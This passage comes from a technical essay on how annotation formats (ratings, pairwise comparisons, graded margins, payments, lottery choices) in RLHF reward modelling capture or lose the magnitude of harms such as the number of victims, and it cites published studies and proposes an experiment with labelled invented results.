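Some people also give higher ratings overall than others. In *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated how harmful prompts about disability were. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Averaging over a category removes much of the noise, and their agreement about the severity of individual prompts was only moderate (0.43 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect).

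When different people rate two responses separately, differences in their strictness alone can reverse the order of the ratings. To attribute a reversal to the format, researchers would need the same people to rate both responses, or enough people for those differences to average out.

### Both formats on hateful language

The studies closest to a direct test on harm concern hateful language. In *Annotating Hate Speech*, Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019) had people judge 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. In one task, people rated each tweet from +1 (positive) to −3 (open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination). In another, they saw four tweets at a time and picked the most and the least hateful. Each tweet appeared in four such sets, and its score was the share of times people picked it as most hateful minus the share of times they picked it as least hateful.

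The two methods scored the same tweets very differently. Fewer than 3% fell in the most hateful band of the rating scale, while the comparison scores spread widely and leaned slightly towards the hateful end. This difference arose partly because people making comparisons had to pick a most hateful tweet even when all four were mild. The comparisons labelled between 153 and 1,782 tweets as hateful, depending on where the researchers set the cutoff.

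Comparisons still produced labels that a classifier could predict more accurately. The researchers converted both sets of scores into yes-or-no labels and trained a simple classifier on each. With the best cutoffs, the classifier scored 0.644 when trained on comparisons and 0.594 when trained on ratings, on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. It scored 0.627 when trained on labels from people who had simply answered yes or no. Each classifier was tested on labels from its own format, so a higher score could just mean that those labels were easier to predict.

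Poletto and colleagues compared the spread of the labels and the classifiers, but did not count how often the formats put the same two tweets in opposite orders. Tontodimamma, Anzani and Fontanella (2022) came closer to this in *Comparison of two annotation schemes to derive offensiveness scores in HurtLex*. They scored the offensiveness of hate words with a five-point scale and with a similar method of picking the best and worst, then analysed the words that received opposite scores. This shows that reversals occur when people judge offensiveness. Neither study tests scope sensitivity, however, because a single offensive word does not involve a number of victims.

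Plenty of data has both kinds of label. PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, has severity labels for 265,000 exchanges and preferences for 166,800 pairs, but the preferences Ji and colleagues collected were not independent of the severity labels.

### The missing experiment

An experiment that settled the question would have to vary what annotators see separately from how they answer. The test with annotators proposed earlier, in which some people rate one response and others rate or compare two, covers three of the four combinations:

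| | Annotators choose | Annotators rate |
|---|---|---|
| One response in view | Is this harmful enough to block? (yes or no) | How harmful is this? (0 to 100) |
| Two responses in view | Which is more harmful? | How harmful is each? (0 to 100) |

An annotator who sees only one response can't choose between two, so a yes-or-no question is the nearest equivalent. To check whether the change of question itself affects the results, some annotators who see two responses should answer the yes-or-no question about each.

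The responses would endanger 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people. The injury would be a day of vomiting, a stay in hospital, permanent kidney damage or death. Half of the responses would also tell the user to lie to an inspector, which makes 48 versions. Researchers could then fit the same formula to each group's answers:

judged harm = constant + n × log₁₀(number of victims) + injury + lie

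The slope n is how much judged harm rises when ten times as many people are at risk. "Injury" has a separate value for each kind of injury, so the steps from vomiting to death don't have to be equal. "Lie" is how much the lie adds.

The slopes for ratings are in points, while those for choices describe changes in probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. They aren't directly comparable. Dividing the amount for the lie by n solves this, because it gives the number of tenfold increases in victims that would outweigh the lie. The pesticide responses differ by one tenfold increase, so B is worse if the result is below 1 and A is worse if it is above 1. With invented results:

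| Group | n | Lie | Lie ÷ n | Worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in view, yes or no | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | A |
| One in view, rating | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | A |
| Two in view, choice | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | B |
| Two in view, rating | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | B |

In this example, evaluation mode reverses the order and the response scale makes no difference. Dividing the amount for each injury by n would likewise show whether comparison changes how people weigh the number of victims against the severity of the harm. Researchers should also check whether n is constant across the range, since people may respond to an increase from 1 victim to 10 but not from 10,000 to 100,000.

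A flat slope could mean that people ignore the number or that they answer carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues offer a way to tell these apart. They compared prompts where one was expected to be rated more harmful than the other, such as two similar requests that target children under 12 and teenagers. They counted a person's ratings as consistent if the prompt expected to be more harmful scored over 15 points higher, as a violation if it scored over 15 points lower, and as marginal otherwise. If the same test were applied to responses that differ only in the number of victims, many marginal results would suggest that people overlook the number, and many violations would suggest careless or arbitrary answers.

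Each of the four groups should also be matched with a second group that does the same task. Disagreement between the matched groups would show how much noise to expect when the format stays the same, a figure missing from Bansal and colleagues' test of paired ratings. Annotators who choose between two items should be able to call a tie, and researchers should report ties separately from reversals.

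If ratings vary by about 25 points, as Erlandsson's did, the test would need roughly 840 ratings of single responses and another 840 from pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in n between the two ways of viewing.

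## How much of the magnitude reaches the reward model

Even if annotators consider the extra 2,700 people when they compare the pesticide responses, their labels can leave out the size of the harm, and the reward model learns only from those labels.

### What two responses have in common

Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt. Adding any constant c to both scores leaves the Bradley–Terry probability unchanged:

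σ((h(B) + c) − (h(A) + c)) = σ(h(B) − h(A))

The loss depends only on this probability, so it doesn't change either, even if c differs between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves the same result for rankings of any number of responses.

Suppose one user asks how to contaminate a city's reservoir. Two responses would each endanger 100,000 people, but one is slightly easier to follow. Another user asks how to dodge a parking fine, and again one of two bad answers is slightly easier to follow. If annotators split the same way on both pairs, all three of these sets of scores fit their choices equally well:

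| | Reservoir answers | Parking answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Reservoir far worse | 101 and 102 | 1 and 2 |
| Parking far worse | 1 and 2 | 101 and 102 |

Both reservoir answers threaten the same people, so the number of people at risk is one of the factors that cancel when the answers are compared. That number affects the pesticide comparison only because the two responses endanger different numbers of people.

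The missing constant doesn't matter for some purposes. *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that it doesn't change which language model is best under the usual training objective. A model has to answer whatever prompt it gets, so it can't lower its harm score by answering the parking question instead of the reservoir one.

The constant does matter when a developer compares scores across prompts. *Llama 2* (2023) describes treating any response with a safety score below 0.15 as unsafe, whatever the prompt. On test data, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it. A developer can't work out where to set such a threshold from comparisons alone.

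A reward model uses a single network to score responses to every prompt, so it will put the reservoir and parking answers at some level relative to each other. But Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that nothing in the data supports that relative level if annotators only compared reservoir answers with each other and parking answers with each other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, gives the general condition that comparisons can determine all the scores, up to one shared constant, only if they connect every item to every other, directly or through other items.

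### Gaps that come from disagreement

Within a prompt, the Bradley–Terry model does assign a size to the gap between two scores, but that size comes entirely from how often annotators disagree. If a share p of them pick B as more harmful, the gap that fits their choices is:

h(B) − h(A) = log(p / (1 − p))

| Annotators who pick B | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
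| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 100% | No finite value |

Nearly everyone would say that advice that kills two people is worse than advice that kills one, and that advice that kills 10,000 is also worse than advice that kills one. If annotators are unanimous in both comparisons, the two sets of labels are identical. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes the same point with a spelling correction and a correction to dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important.

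A difference that annotators dispute can end up with a smaller gap than a trivial one they agree on. If 75% of annotators pick B in the pesticide pair, its gap is less than a quarter of the gap for any pair on which 99% agree.

Developers also rarely have enough labels to measure disagreement. Most pairs get a single label, which looks the same as a unanimous vote. Kaufmann and colleagues note that fitting such labels could in principle push the gaps between scores towards infinity, and that the gaps stay finite largely because the network tends to give similar responses similar scores. More labels per pair would help least with the largest differences. If 99% of all annotators would pick B, a sample of 100 would still be unanimous about 37% of the time. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) shows that errors in the estimated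 probability distort the gap more as the vote becomes more lopsided. By its formula, a small error distorts the gap about 25 times as much at 99% as at 50%.

Annotators can also disagree for reasons other than a small difference in harm. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a model in which some prompts produce noisier choices than others. In that model, the choices reveal only the gap divided by the noise. A 90% majority could mean a gap of 2.2 on a clear prompt or 22 on a prompt with ten times the noise. Long technical answers could therefore get small gaps because annotators struggle to tell which is more dangerous.

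Comparisons can still convey some information about magnitude if annotators make mistakes about close cases. Suppose 75% of them pick the larger harm whenever one response would cause twice as many deaths as the other. Each doubling then adds 1.1 to the score, and 10,000 deaths score 14.6 points above one death. But the 1.1 reflects how reliably annotators notice a doubling, not how much worse they think it is. If they noticed every doubling, the gaps between scores would again have no finite size.

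In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, Bradley–Terry models learned something about the size of differences, but a method that also used simulated response times learned more. The simulated annotators made more mistakes on close pairs, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

### When the size of a gap matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough if a developer generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the best one. But RLHF usually maximises an average score over many prompts and the responses a model might give, and an average depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

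Whitfill and Slocum prove that this can lead to the wrong model. Suppose Model 1 gives a safer answer about the reservoir and Model 2 gives a safer answer about the parking fine. One developer cares more about the reservoir and another about the fine, but they agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their comparison data are identical. Any training method that uses only those data must give both developers the same model, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

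Such trade-offs occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples while training a model on comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. A developer would want those to be the least important examples, but the comparisons don't show which examples matter least.

### What ratings lose

Annotators rate each response on its own, so ratings don't leave an additive constant undetermined, as pairwise comparisons do. Annotators can also give 10,000 deaths a higher score than two deaths, even if they all agree that both are worse than one. But the scale limits how far apart the scores can be, and training then averages them.

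On the invented scale, one death scores 8, 10,000 deaths score 9.5, and a harmless answer scores 0. Two hypothetical models answer the same question. The first always gives advice that kills one person. The second gives a harmless answer 99% of the time and advice that kills 10,000 people 1% of the time.

| | Always kills one person | 1% chance of killing 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 8 | 0.095 |
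| Expected deaths | 1 | 100 |

Training that minimises the expected score strongly favours the second model, although that model kills 100 times as many people on average. It would do so until the chance of disaster reached 84%. The annotators correctly rated 10,000 deaths as worse than one. The error arises only when training treats their ratings, 9.5 and 8, as amounts of harm.

A scale with tenfold steps would give expected scores of 1 and 0.05, still in the wrong order.

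This assumes that 10,000 deaths are 10,000 times as bad as one, which not everyone believes. If harm grows with the number of deaths raised to a power a, the 1% risk is worse than the certain death only when a is above 0.5. In the American crime survey, the scores for deaths from polluted water implied an exponent of 0.23. Someone whose judgments followed that exponent would consider the certain death worse. A rating of 9.5 therefore doesn't show whether the annotator was giving a sincere opinion or had run out of room on the scale.

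### Comparisons across prompts

Annotators could compare a reservoir answer directly with a parking answer. If they said the reservoir answer was worse, scores that rate the parking answer as much worse would no longer fit the data.

Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt comparisons with six language models and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, either between two responses to the same prompt or between responses to prompts chosen at random. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to new prompts. The reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses, and their advantage was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality.

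Two features of the test weaken the result as evidence about harm. First, an existing reward model supplied the labels, so a single scale already covered every prompt. Human annotators might not have such a scale, and might find it hard to compare a poisoning with a fraud. Second, the test measured only how well the reward models chose among responses to the same prompt, where the missing constant has no effect. The improvement probably came from giving the reward models more varied pairs, and the test doesn't show whether they learned which prompts involve greater harm.

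Even with human labels, cross-prompt comparisons would mainly restore the order of seriousness. If every annotator said that poisoning a city is worse than dodging a fine, the data would rank the reservoir answers higher but wouldn't determine by how much.

### Grades and margins

Another fix is to ask annotators how much worse one response is than the other. For *Llama 2*, annotators chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The researchers subtracted a margin from the score gap in the loss, and one version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades. The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference, but pushed scores towards the extremes.

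Meta later dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it helped less as the amount of data grew. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding a margin raised the score on safety tasks from 90.5 to 94.6 but left the overall score at 91.5. Their annotators agreed only moderately on the grades, with a kappa of 0.489 before the researchers removed outliers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, notes that training on the strength of preferences has not become standard practice.

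Annotators' reports of how strong their preferences are may not add much. Kaufmann and colleagues used a dataset in which people marked each preference as slight or clear. Using those marks improved the reward model's score on a general benchmark by 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Using agreement among four annotators improved it by 3.0 points. As described earlier, though, agreement is a weak measure of how much worse one harm is than another, because people can agree just as fully about a small difference as about an enormous one.

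Margins also depend on numbers that the developer makes up. Nothing in the annotators' answers shows that "significantly better" is three times as large a difference as "slightly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn from the data where one grade ends and the next begins. On new pairs, their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. But if a model puts every training pair in the correct grade, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing the scores without limit, so the researchers had to add a penalty on large scores.

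Khorasani and colleagues found that known margins do fix the scale for a prompt when the margins between its responses don't add up. Suppose annotators compare three responses, and the margins are 1 between the first and second and 1 between the second and third. If the margin between the first and third is 2, the scale stays undetermined. If it is 3, the mismatch fixes the scale. However, this needs more than one comparison per prompt, and most prompts in the researchers' training data had only one pair.

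For large harms, the main difficulty is that the scale stops at "much worse". An annotator who calls ten deaths "much worse" than one can't give a stronger answer when comparing 10,000 deaths with one.

### Putting a price on the difference

Payment amounts have no upper limit, unlike a rating scale with a top grade. Whitfill and Slocum had five people say how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. They trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices. The two models picked the better response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), but the amounts helped with the more important pairs. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with higher payments, the model trained on amounts scored 56.7% and the other 52.8%.

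The data covered general quality as well as harmlessness, and the payments were hypothetical. Payments are also a risky measure of the size of a harm, since those in the bird study hardly depended on the number of birds. An annotator can compare two responses, but when both threaten the same number of people, that number is as hard to judge as it would be if the responses were evaluated separately.

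### Choices between risks

Whitfill and Slocum suggest choices between lotteries as a subject for future research. Applied to harm, a question might read:

> Which is worse? (A: advice that is certain to kill one person. B: advice that has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people and otherwise does no harm.)

The researcher would vary the chance in B until the annotator found the two equally bad. The method relies on the expected utility property, which *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of AI models' own preferences, describes in general terms. For harm, it means that a gamble is as bad as the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If no harm counts as zero, the balancing chance shows how many times as bad the larger harm is:

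| Chance of 10,000 deaths that seems as bad as one certain death | How many times as bad as one death |
|---|---|
| 84% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 |

An ordinary comparison between one death and 10,000 would give the same answer in every row.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a related result about decisions. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the diagnosis is always certain, all sensible doctors make the same decisions, which reveal nothing about how bad they consider each mistake. But a doctor who starts treating patients once the chance of a heart attack reaches 10% must consider a missed heart attack nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment. The most informative cases are close to the point where the doctor's decision changes, so a developer should choose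 risks that annotators find hard to rank.

The result assumes that the doctor minimises expected loss, at least among the rules the doctor considers, but annotators may not do this. An annotator might refuse to accept a certain death whatever the alternative, or might fear a catastrophe so much that they reject even a tiny chance of it. Their choices would then reflect both how bad they think the harm is and how they feel about risk. Laidlaw and Russell also warn that people may give biased answers to abstract questions about choices, which is one reason they prefer to study decisions people make in practice.

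Small probabilities are also hard to judge, as research by Corso and colleagues on risks of death suggests. Annotators might treat 1% and 0.01% as about the same, which would change the answer by a factor of 100.

A developer could avoid tiny probabilities by using smaller steps, comparing one certain death with a chance of ten deaths, then ten certain deaths with a chance of 100, and so on up to 10,000. But errors would multiply across the steps. If annotators judged the two options in each step equally bad at a 12.5% chance instead of 10%, each harm would seem eight times as bad as the one before it, and 10,000 deaths would seem about 4,100 times as bad as one.

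The reward model must also score each gamble in proportion to its probability, so that a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths gets 1% of the score for 10,000 deaths. If the developer has it score the gamble as an ordinary response, the choice again shows only which of two items is worse.
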